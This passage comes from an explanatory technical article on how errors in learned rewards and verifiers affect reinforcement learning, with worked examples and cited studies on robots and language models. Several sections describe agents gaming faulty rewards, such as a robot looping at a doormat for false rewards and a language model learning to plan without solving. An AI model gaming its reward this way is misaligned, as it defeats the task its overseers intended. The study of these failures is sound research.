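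The ratio in this room was 2.05 billion, which greatly exaggerates the problem. The error on visible rewards had fallen almost to zero, and dividing by it gave an enormous result. If the error on hidden rewards is 0.4 and the error on visible rewards is 0.0001, the ratio is 4,000. If further training reduces the error on visible rewards to 0.0000000002 and leaves the error on hidden rewards unchanged, the ratio rises to two billion, although the robot treats the cacti exactly as before. The reported margin of error, 68 trillion, is more than 30,000 times the ratio itself. The ratio shows only that the reward model did far worse on hidden rewards than on visible ones. The number of times the robot watered a cactus is a better measure of the harm.

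### Training on pessimistic predictions

Mohammedalamen and Bowling's remedy uses the disagreement between reward models as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. They tested it in a room where the monitored half contained both plants and cacti, so the robot could learn about each. The unmonitored half contained plants, cacti and four novel plants, with codes that never appeared in the monitored half. The method works as follows:

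1. Train 500 reward models on the same monitored data, each from different random starting parameters.
2. Draw N of these models at random and let each predict the reward for an action in a given state.
3. Average the k lowest predictions and ignore the others.
4. Repeat the draw many times and average the results.
5. Train the policy on this final average instead of on one model's prediction.

The original method, for tasks where every reward is visible, selects the k models under which the current policy performs worst. The version for monitored tasks instead averages the k lowest reward predictions. In both versions, a smaller k relative to N makes the agent more cautious.

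Suppose ten models predict these rewards for watering a novel plant: 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, −0.5, −0.8 and −1.2. Their average is 0.15, so watering looks slightly better than doing nothing, which earns 0. The average of the lowest five is −0.52, so an agent trained on that lower average would leave the plant alone. For a familiar dry plant, all ten models predict about 1, so the average of the lowest five is also about 1 and the agent still waters it.

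The researchers compared a policy trained on a single reward model with three policies that used ten models per draw. The table shows how many times per episode each policy watered each type of plant, averaged over 30 runs.

| Plant | Single model | All 10 | Lowest 5 of 10 | Lowest 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Familiar, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
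| Novel (1, 0, 0) | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Novel (1, 1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Novel (0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Novel (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The single-model policy watered one novel plant, (1, 0, 0), about as often as the familiar plants. Its code is the exact opposite of the cactus code, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the reward model treated it as a "super-plant". The average for this plant has a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 8.02, so runs that differed only in their random numbers behaved very differently.

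Most of the improvement came from averaging. Averaging all ten models' predictions, without pessimism, reduced the watering of this plant from 4.01 to 1.23. Pessimism reduced it further, to 0.82 with the lowest five predictions and 0.75 with the lowest one. But the most cautious policy also watered familiar plants about 12% less than the policy that used all ten predictions. All three policies still watered familiar plants more than the single-model policy did, probably because the average of many models is more accurate than one model.

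The experiment measures how often the robot watered the novel plants, not whether they needed water. If they did need it, a cautious robot would have wrongly left them dry. The method also depends on the models disagreeing. If all 500 models had learned that cacti should get water, even the lowest prediction would have been too high.

### Robots with new objects and scenes

Real robots encounter a much wider range of objects than the grid contains. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes two ways in which a reward learned from demonstrations can fail with new objects. The reward model may learn the wrong rule. If a person always keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, the model may learn "avoid laptops" when the person meant "keep liquids away from electronics". Or the model may learn a rule that works for the training objects but gives arbitrary scores to others. For example, a reward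 trained on packing paintbrushes for an art class may give modelling clay almost any score.

Their method leaves the learned reward unchanged and translates the new scene into familiar terms. A language model compares what the person did with ordinary robot behaviour and describes the person's aim, such as "pack art supplies". It then classifies each new object by whether it serves that aim. The reward model scores an object that does, such as clay, as if it were a familiar one, such as a paintbrush, and treats the other new objects as irrelevant.

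Amin and colleagues tested this with simulated robot arms on four tasks, using a pool of more than 50 objects. Each method had to predict which of two movements a person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best way of matching objects by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on moving a mug and sweeping up a spill. Matching by appearance confused paintbrushes with broomsticks, and matching by name confused them with toothbrushes. But every method in the comparison translated the objects in some way, so the results show which translation works best but not how badly the untranslated reward fails. GIFT also needs a written description of each object, which a real robot would have to get from its cameras.

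In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) measured the failure of unmodified rewards more directly. They recorded 976 attempts at tasks at three institutions, using scenes and camera angles that none of the reward models had been trained on. Each model estimated the robot's progress from the videos.

On successful attempts, the score from a version of their own model trained only on progress labels had a correlation of 0.93 with elapsed time. But a model can pass this test by raising its score steadily, whatever the robot does. A harder test is to rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. On this test, the same version scored only 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance. If there were no ties, it would have ordered about 66% of pairs correctly. Training it to compare pairs of videos raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed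 attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64, or about 82% of pairs. Much of the problem was therefore that successful demonstrations contain little information about what failure looks like.

A reward model that does well on one benchmark may still score unreliably in a new scene. *RoboReward* (2026) introduced two reward models that ranked first and fourth out of 22 on its own benchmark of 2,831 episodes with 14 types of robot. In new scenes tested by Liang and colleagues, the two models scored 0.50 and 0.47 on the ranking test. When the smaller one supplied the reward for a real robot arm, it often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object. These results come from the developers of a competing model, but they show a specific false positive in a model that ranked well on its benchmark.

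A policy can fail in a new scene even when its reward remains accurate there. In *RoboScape-R* (2025), policies learned to put a green pepper on a plate in simulation and then had to do the same with garlic. A separately trained reward module gave meaningless scores in the new scene, while a rule based on the simulator's physical state remained accurate. But the policy trained with that rule also failed with the garlic. Only the policy trained with rewards from a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change, completed the task.

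### New wording, new preferences and new tasks

Language models show more clearly how training on one answer changes the score of another. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of turning a language model into a reward model. An explicit reward model adds a small layer that converts the network's internal representation of an answer, a list of numbers, into a score. An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much more probable it has become since training began.

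For an explicit model whose representations stay fixed, one training step on a preferred answer and a rejected answer changes the score of a new answer by approximately

$$\Delta r_{\text{new}} = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

Here h is an answer's representation, η is the step size, and g is a positive number that is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, if the preferred answer is at (2, 1) and the rejected one is at (0, 1), the difference is (2, 0). The bracket then equals 3 for a new answer at (1.5, 0.3), so its score rises, and −2 for one at (−1, 2), so its score falls.

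The reward model gives similar scores to inputs that its network represents similarly. This helps when two sentences have the same meaning, but it causes harm when the network represents black bark and wet soil similarly, because training on any clip that raises the score for wet soil then also raises the score for pots covered in bark.

In an implicit model, the exact words matter much more. Alternative words compete for probability at each position, so making one phrasing more likely can make another phrasing of the same answer less likely. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both types ranked the original answers perfectly. On reworded answers, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the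 time, so training had reversed the implicit models' preferences for the new wording.

This advantage does not extend to every kind of unfamiliar input. When Razin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit models on general chat data and tested them on mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better. Explicit models also lose accuracy on reworded answers in more realistic tests. *reWordBench* (2025) found that leading reward models were fragile under small input changes that should not have affected the ranking.

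Reward models also struggle when the right answer depends on an unusual preference. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers in different styles to each of 1,097 tasks, and wrote a prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer from a pair 69.97% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The best score for picking it from all four was 49.27% (guessing would give 25%). The models responded to the stated preference, but often too weakly to choose the answer that fitted it.

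Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, looked for errors where reward models disagree. They generated answers to 1,000 rewritten prompts and, for every pairing of ten reward models, selected the ten pairs of answers on which the two disagreed most. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged which answer was better. The reward models agreed with it between 24.9% and 91.6% of the time. These figures are closer to win rates in a tournament than to ordinary accuracy rates, because when two models prefer opposite answers, one of them must disagree with the judge. This is also why the average over all ten was about 50%.

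Four reward models appear in the detailed results of both studies:

| Reward model | Zhou and Li: correct pairs | Luo and colleagues: agreement with judge |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 67.99% | 24.9% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.33% | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.66% | 44.1% |

The two models that ranked highest in the first test ranked lowest in the second. Errors by the judge may explain part of the difference. But *Reward Auditor* (2025) gives another reason to doubt the second model in the table. In its chat tests, all ten types of input disturbance affected this model at the strictest significance level used, compared with four for the model that came first in Luo and colleagues' tournament. We therefore cannot tell from a single ranking which reward model will perform best on unfamiliar inputs in general.

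Which part of the input is unfamiliar also matters. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a model to tell successful from failed attempts by language-model agents, and measured how often it scored a random success above a random failure. Guessing would give 0.5. On attempts by an agent missing from the training data, the model reached 0.795 when trained on one other agent and 0.835 when trained on two, close to the figure of about 0.86 for familiar agents. All these agents worked on the same tasks. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the trained model did no better than an untrained network, and sometimes worse, however many benchmarks the training data covered.

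A reward model can also carry a harmful preference into new situations. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), reward models learned from 1,000 pairs of answers giving advice on subjects such as medicine, money and home safety. Those that had learned to prefer harmful advice also preferred harmful answers when the questions were general and open-ended, while a control trained on harmless data did not. The mistake came from the training data, even though it appeared on unfamiliar questions.

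## How a wrong reward in one state changes behaviour in others

A false reward can change what an agent does in states where every reward is correct. The agent adds up rewards over time, so a reward that is too high can attract it from many steps away. Its network also gives similar states similar values, which spreads the error to states the agent has never visited. And because the agent chooses the actions with the highest estimated values, it often chooses ones it has overestimated.

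### Adding up rewards over time

Suppose the office robot earns a true reward of 1 for watering a fern, which it can do on its fifth step, and the episode then ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, that reward is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.656, at the start. The reward model also gives a false reward of 0.1 for facing a dark doormat. If the robot can collect this only once, it is worth at most 0.1, and the fern is the better choice. If the robot can collect it at every step by staying at the mat, it is worth

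$$0.1 + 0.1(0.9) + 0.1(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.9} = 1.0$$

A robot that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay at the mat and let the fern dry out, because eleven steps there are already worth more than 0.656. The endless false rewards are worth exactly as much as the fern, so from anywhere in the office the robot will head for the mat or the fern, whichever it can reach sooner.

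A more patient agent is easier to mislead. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fern is worth 0.961 at the start, but staying at the mat is worth 10. Even a false reward of 0.01 per step would make staying at the mat worth more than the fern.

All this assumes that the robot knows about the fern. Before it has watered anything, its estimates for the rest of the office may all be 0, so a single false reward of 0.1 makes the mat look like the best place to go.

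These sums follow from the definition of the return, but experiments are needed to show whether a real agent falls into such a trap. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a process reward model, which scores each step of a written solution instead of only the final answer. In one example, the reward model gave high scores to opening steps that only planned the solution and negative scores to later steps with mistakes. Training on the sum of the scores made planning more likely, and the language model learned to plan without solving anything.

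A solution's reward can be the sum of its step scores or their minimum, which depends only on the worst step. If three planning steps score 0.5 each and a wrong step scores −0.2, the sum is 1.3 and the minimum is −0.2. Ten more planning steps would add 5 to the sum but leave the minimum unchanged. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps and the average reached 49.3. The reward model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the scores were combined. Training with the minimum also failed eventually, when at about step 270 the learned reward rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply.

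### Sharing features between states

If an agent keeps its values in a table, a false reward in one state changes another state's value only if the agent can move between them. A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so learning about one state can improve or worsen predictions about similar states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the possible improvement as the main reason to use a neural network.

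The simplest case is a value function with a single weight, w. Let x be the darkness of the surface in front of the robot, and let the value of a state be

$$V(s) = w\,x(s)$$

The doormat has a darkness of 1.0, and a pot covered in black bark has 0.9. The weight starts at 0. The robot pours water on the mat, gets a false reward of 1, and the episode ends. The update changes the weight by the step size times the error times the darkness. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.1, the mat's value to 0.1 and the bark's value to 0.09. If the robot keeps returning to the mat, the weight approaches 1 and the bark's value approaches 0.9, although the robot has never visited the pot.

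Later visits to the bark correct the error only partly. If the robot visits both places equally often and correctly gets 0 at the bark, the weight settles near 0.55. The mat then has a value of 0.55 and the bark 0.50, so the bark's value is still far too high. A larger network could learn to separate the two, but it would need data from both.

In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) measured where real networks lie between a single weight and a table. They updated a network on one state, recorded how its estimates for many other states changed, and repeated this for each state. A network behaves like the single weight if every update shifts all the estimates in the same pattern, and like a table if each update changes only the estimate for the updated state.

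When deep Q-networks began training on Atari games, an update for one state also changed their value estimates for many others. In games with frequent rewards, updates soon came to resemble those of a table, which stores each state's values separately, but in games where the agent found no reward, they continued to spread between states. In a second set of games, policy networks kept more of this spread early in training than a separate network that learned only values.

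Lyle and colleagues trace the change to the way a value update uses the next state's estimate. Suppose every estimate is 1 too low. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 0.9 too low as well, so the update sees an error of only 0.1. Now suppose the estimates are alternately 1 too low and 1 too high along the agent's path. Where the estimate is too low, the target is 0.9 too high, and the update sees an error of 1.9. For a table of values and a fixed policy, the part of the error that follows pattern i shrinks over training time t as

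$$\text{error}_i(t) = e^{-t(1 - \gamma\lambda_i)}\,\text{error}_i(0)$$

Here λ is 1 for an error that is the same in every state and −1 for one that changes sign at every step. The alternating error therefore shrinks 19 times as fast as the constant one, so value learning picks up abrupt differences between states first and their common level last. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network trained on targets with such abrupt differences learns to distinguish between states.

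This should limit how far a false reward spreads through a trained value network, but it should also limit the spread of correct lessons. The experiments used correct rewards, so the claim about false rewards is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because an update works the same way whether or not its reward is right. Some direct evidence supports the claim about correct lessons. A fresh network trained to copy a finished PPO policy did as well as the original or better on new game levels, and clearly better in several games. Unlike the original, the copy had never learned from the jagged early targets.

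Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, found that Q-learning updates had the same weak spread in three Atari games. When a network learned from an expert's finished value estimates, an update on one moment of play also reduced the error for moments up to about ten steps before and after it. With Q-learning, the effect on neighbouring moments was more than ten times smaller. Across their value-learning experiments, networks whose updates spread less tended to do worse on new data, but this link was weak, and the amount of training data explained almost all of the differences.

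Poor value estimates may also have causes other than memorisation. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) attributes overfitting in value learning to small networks being trained on targets that keep changing. *WCM* (2026) reports that, for robots that follow written instructions, replacing the value function with a constant 0 improved performance outside the training conditions and kept it similar within them. This suggests that the learned values were harmful outside the training conditions, but it doesn't show how.

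### Memorising false rewards or averaging them out

A network that can tell states apart can also learn a different false reward for each. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) tested this in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* by corrupting rewards. They divided the state space of a task into regions and, with probability p, multiplied the reward in a region by a random number between −1 and 1. Each starting situation had its own fixed multipliers. These errors are systematic, so revisiting a region from the same start does not average them out.

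The agents trained on the corrupted reward from either 1 or 100 starting situations, and the researchers then scored them on the true reward in new ones. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, agents with one starting situation learned the corrupted reward. Agents with 100 largely ignored the corruption and learned the true task, but their performance collapsed when p reached 1. The results were similar in Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball into a box.

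At p = 0.5, a region keeps its true reward half the time and otherwise gets a multiplier that averages 0, so the average multiplier is 0.5. Over 100 starting situations, the average will usually be within about 0.06 of 0.5, which leaves a weaker reward that still has the correct sign. With one starting situation there is no averaging, and each region has a one in four chance of a reward with the wrong sign. At p = 1, the average multiplier is 0, so no true signal remains.

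The Cartpole result is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Zhang, Ballas and Pineau point out, any policy that finds a positive reward and keeps the episode going will also balance the pole, even if the reward was false. A policy can't succeed this way in Thrower, but the results with a single starting situation varied much more between runs.

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018), led by a different Zhang, shows that 100 situations are not always enough. The researchers placed good and bad objects in mazes and flipped the sign of each object's reward with a fixed probability. Each flip was permanent within a maze. When the probability is 0.5, an object's appearance does not predict its reward, so an agent can do well in training only by memorising individual mazes. Agents trained on small sets of mazes still came close to the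 maximum training reward. Even agents trained on 10,000 of the hardest mazes earned much more in training than an untrained agent would, but they scored far lower on new mazes.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau attribute the averaging in Cartpole to the network's limited capacity. Their image results support this: in a task where an agent uncovers and classifies a picture, a larger network memorised all the random labels they gave to 10,000 handwritten digits. The mazes may also have been easier to recognise than Cartpole's starting positions, which would help an agent learn a separate false reward for each. More varied training therefore protects against local reward errors only while the agent does not learn them one by one.

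### Choosing the highest estimate

Random errors average out only in states the agent visits often. If each reward has a random error with standard deviation σ, the average reward over n tries of an action has a typical error of σ/√n, which is 0.5σ after 4 tries and 0.1σ after 100.

Taking the highest of several estimates turns this random error into a consistent overestimate. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0 and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest of ten standard normal numbers averages about 1.54, so

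$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat{Q}(a)\right] \approx \frac{1.54\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

| Visits to each action | Typical error of one estimate, σ = 1 | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Even when each value estimate is unbiased, the highest one is too high on average. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this maximisation bias, or the optimizer's curse. Reducing the bias to a fifth of its size takes 25 times as many visits.

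A value update passes the overestimate back to earlier states. The robot's estimated value for stepping into a storeroom with ten worthless actions, each tried 4 times, is on average 0.9 × 0.77, or 0.69, slightly more than the 0.656 for watering the fern.

The bias also favours actions the agent has rarely tried. If all ten actions are equally good, and the agent has tried nine of them 100 times each and the tenth only 4 times, the tenth has the highest estimate about 38% of the time. Further tries tend to correct an estimate that is too high, but an action whose estimate is too low may not be tried again, so its error can last much longer.

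The errors need not come from noisy rewards. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that if m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates sum to zero, with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

For ten actions with a typical error of 0.5, the overestimate is at least 0.17, whatever caused the errors and however they depend on each other. In one demonstration, ten equally good actions were given exact values at some states, and a smooth curve was fitted to each action's values. Although these values had no noise, the highest curve lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible curve fitted the known states perfectly but made larger errors between them, which led to larger overestimates. This is also a plausible reason the Amidar agent overestimated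 its future reward on boards it had never seen.

The standard deep Q-network overestimated values in all 49 Atari games tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell just as its estimates rose sharply. Van Hasselt and colleagues then had one network choose the best next action and an older copy of it supply that action's value, so an error in one was less likely to affect both the choice and the value. With no other change, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7% of the human level, and from 47.5% to 88.4% when games began from positions reached by a human player. These experiments show that overestimates can damage a policy, but not how much damage noisy rewards would add, because the games were deterministic and their rewards correct.

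In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) added noise to the reward in Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to reach a hilltop. The reward for each step averaged −1, plus or minus a random amount. With little noise, Q-learning and three variants did about equally well. When the noise had a standard deviation of 50, ordinary Q-learning could not reach the hilltop within 5,000 steps, even after 1,000 practice episodes. A variant that uses the lowest of several estimates for each action was less affected by increasing noise. This variant reduces both the bias and the random variation of the estimates, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two reductions.

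Overestimates can help or hurt learning, depending on whether the noisy part of the environment is worth visiting. In a smaller test, one choice ended the episode with a reward of 0, and the other led to eight actions with very noisy rewards. Overestimation drew Q-learning towards the noisy actions. This slowed learning when their rewards averaged −0.1. When they averaged +0.1, it helped Q-learning find the better choice fastest, while a method designed to avoid overestimates settled on the worse one.

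### One false reward that counts many times

Shared features and the choice of the highest estimate can reinforce each other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a loop that starts with any positive reward:

1. The agent gets a reward for an action, and the update raises that action's value in the current state.
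2. The next state looks similar, so the network raises the same action's value there too.
3. That action now has the highest value in the next state, so the next update uses it as the target.
4. The higher target raises the action's value in the first state again.

If the two values rise together, each repetition replaces the estimate Q with r + γQ. For a reward of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the estimate goes from 0.1 to 0.19, then 0.271, and eventually approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0. This is the value of collecting the false reward at every step forever, though the agent may have collected it only once. The doormat would then have a higher estimated value than the fern even if it gave a reward only once.

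This limit assumes that the agent replays one memory over and over and learns nothing else about the next state. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in the Atari game Alien. In the agent's stored experiences, the next action it rated highest was the same as its last one much more often than chance would predict with 18 possible actions. Some of this repetition may be harmless, since repeating an action often makes sense when moving through a maze. They also tried to break the loop by preventing the update from choosing the same action again after a positive reward. This clearly helped in Alien, but in three other games it made little difference or slightly lowered the score. The rewards in all four games were correct, so the loop's effect on false rewards is inferred from the mechanism.

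### Noise and the ability to learn later

A mistaken estimate does less harm if the agent can still correct it. Networks can gradually lose the ability to learn from new data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. An agent whose network loses this ability early may keep errors from its first experiences, when it had few visits per state to average over.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether noise speeds up plasticity loss. They trained agents on three simulated walking and running tasks and added random noise to the agents' observations or actions. To measure plasticity, they trained the value network to match its own outputs plus small random changes, and checked how much of the change it could learn in a fixed number of steps.

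On the hardest-hit task, running on four legs, agents lost more plasticity as observation noise increased, and most of the agents that learned nothing had lost nearly all of it. On the easiest task, noise preserved plasticity. Most of the loss happened very early in training. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder tasks. The overall advantage of resetting grew with observation noise, as expected if lost plasticity is part of the damage, but it did not grow with action noise.

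The worst failures occurred because the four-legged agent's value estimates rose out of control under heavy observation noise, and training never recovered. Gradual loss of plasticity did less damage.

How an agent explores may also matter. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that in PPO the spread of the policy's actions significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses.

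Neither study added noise to the reward. A noisy reward also makes the targets of value updates noisy, so it could plausibly cause the same early loss. But reward noise alone could do less damage, because it leaves the agent's observations intact, while observation noise hides part of the state and makes the task harder.

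## What random reward errors do to learning speed and final performance

Random reward errors average out in a value estimate if the agent tries the same action often enough. Policy-gradient methods also average over many attempts at a task, so random errors need not change what they eventually learn. But the errors make the updates weaker or less reliable, and a real training run has a limited number of updates.

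### Errors with an average of zero

The simplest case is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992 that weights each action's update by the raw return from that step onwards. The agent makes K attempts at a task and averages the updates to estimate the gradient, the direction that raises the expected return fastest.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, proved what happens when the agent sees the true reward plus a random error at every step. If g is the true gradient and ĝ is the estimate, then

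$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = g, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\hat g] \le \mathrm{Var}_0[\hat g] + \frac{\sigma_\eta^2\, H\, W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here Var₀ is the variance without reward errors, σ_η² is the variance of one error, H is the number of steps in an attempt, and γ is the discount factor. W² measures how much a single action can change the parameters. The theorem assumes that the errors have mean zero and the same finite variance, and that they are independent of each other and of the states and actions so far.

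The gradient remains correct on average because REINFORCE multiplies each reward error only by the parameter changes for actions up to that step. The error does not depend on those actions, so its average effect on the parameters is zero.

Suppose the watering robot faces a dry fern and pours with probability 0.5. Pouring earns 1, waiting earns 0, and the episode ends. If the policy has one parameter and uses the standard logistic formula, the gradient estimate from one attempt is 0.5 when the robot pours and 0 when it waits. Its mean is 0.25 and its variance is 0.0625. Adding a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 to the reward leaves the estimate's mean at 0.25 but raises its variance to 1.0625. The robot then needs 17 times as many attempts to estimate the gradient with the same precision.

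In longer tasks, the bound grows with the number of steps and with the weight the agent gives to future rewards. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when it is 0.99. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual increase may be much smaller.

When a verifier awards only 0 or 1, its errors do not average to zero, because an error can only lower the reward of a correct answer or raise that of a wrong one. Timor and colleagues also show that when the average error depends on the state or action, it can shift the gradient, and that more attempts do not remove this shift.

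For random flips, the shift is fairly harmless. If a verifier has 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, a correct answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The gap is 0.6 instead of 1, which is Youden's J:

$$J = 1 - \text{FP rate} - \text{FN rate}$$

The average gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its length. Gupta and Joshi note that this is exact if the algorithm only subtracts the group's average reward. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the result.

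### How error rates set the speed of GRPO

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for how fast a language model improves on one prompt under GRPO. Let p be the share of its answers that are wrong. The derivation has four steps:

1. The average reward is q = (1 − FN rate) − Jp, because correct answers earn 1 − FN rate on average and wrong ones earn J less. Rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
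2. GRPO divides rewards by σ, so the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ.
3. Let a parameter z control p through the logistic formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average update changes z in proportion to −p(1 − p)J/σ. The factor p(1 − p) appears because the update compares correct answers with wrong ones and needs both.
4. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

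With a learning rate of η, the result is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The sign of J determines whether training improves the model. When J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. When J is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so training doesn't consistently favour either. When J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and training makes the model worse.

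The equation describes the average update when steps are small. A real group contains only a few answers, so training fluctuates around the average path, and the fluctuations shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the group size. A lower J weakens the consistent part of the update but not the random part, because GRPO rescales every group's rewards to the same spread. Keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio therefore requires about 1/J² times as many answers, or roughly six times as many at J = 0.4.

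Learning speed also depends on σ, so training with two verifiers that have the same J can progress at different speeds. The table gives J/σ for a perfect verifier and for two verifiers with J = 0.6.

| Share of wrong answers | No errors | 10% false positives, 30% false negatives | 30% false positives, 10% false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
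| 0.2 | 2.50 | 1.22 | 1.45 |

False positives do more harm than false negatives when most answers are wrong, because the verifier has more chances to make them. Suppose 80% of answers are wrong (p = 0.8) and the verifier has a 30% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate. Then 24% of all answers are wrong but rewarded, and only 18% are correct and rewarded, so more than half of the rewards go to wrong answers. If the two error rates are swapped, these shares fall to 8% and 14%, and most rewards go to correct answers. Models often get most of their answers wrong on unfamiliar prompts, so a verifier for such prompts should above all avoid false positives. False negatives do more harm when most answers are right.

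If the model never solves a problem (p = 1), the factor (1 − p)² is zero and the model doesn't learn to solve it. The verifier may still reward some wrong answers by mistake, but there are no correct ones to reinforce. Learning is also slow when successes are rare, and even with a perfect verifier it is about 127 times slower at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. At p = 0.99, adding 10% false negatives slows learning by only another 5%, while adding 10% false positives makes it about 3.5 times slower. The equation treats each prompt separately, but in a real network, training on easier problems might produce the first correct answer to a harder one.

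Rad and colleagues extend the equation to problems with several correct and several wrong methods. When J is positive, the correct method that was most common at the start gradually displaces the other correct ones, while the wrong methods become equally common. The total share of wrong answers falls more slowly when it is spread over many methods. Random errors slow these changes but don't affect which method becomes dominant.

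### Slower learning or a lower final level

Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, a model trained with a noisy verifier should eventually reach the same accuracy as one trained with a perfect verifier. They estimate that it needs about twice as many steps at J = 0.5. This is only approximate, since in the table the speed at J = 0.6 ranges from 49% to 61% of the speed without errors.

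False negatives also make the last few mistakes slower to remove. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of wrong answers late in training falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If it sometimes does, the share falls only in proportion to 1/t. Training ten times as long then reduces the remaining mistakes by a factor of 100 without false negatives, but only 10 with them.

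The promise of equal final accuracy fails if training includes a KL penalty, a common term in the objective that discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually the one it started from. The rewards pull the policy towards correct answers, the penalty pulls it back, and training settles where the two balance. If β is the strength of the penalty and p₀ is the reference model's share of wrong answers, then in the simplest case the final share p satisfies

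$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = -\frac{\eta}{\beta}\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose the reference model gets 80% of its answers wrong and η is ten times β. With a perfect verifier, the share of wrong answers settles at about 13%. With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, it settles at about 27%, and longer training will not lower it. Without the penalty, the same random errors would only delay learning. However, the penalty also keeps the model from losing all of its accuracy when J is negative, though the model still gets worse than its starting point.

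### Testing the equation on code

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to write Python programs. Unit tests gave the correct verdict on each program, and they flipped some of these verdicts at random. Training made two passes through 10,239 problems (1,410 steps), with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first try. The results are averages over five runs.

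| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

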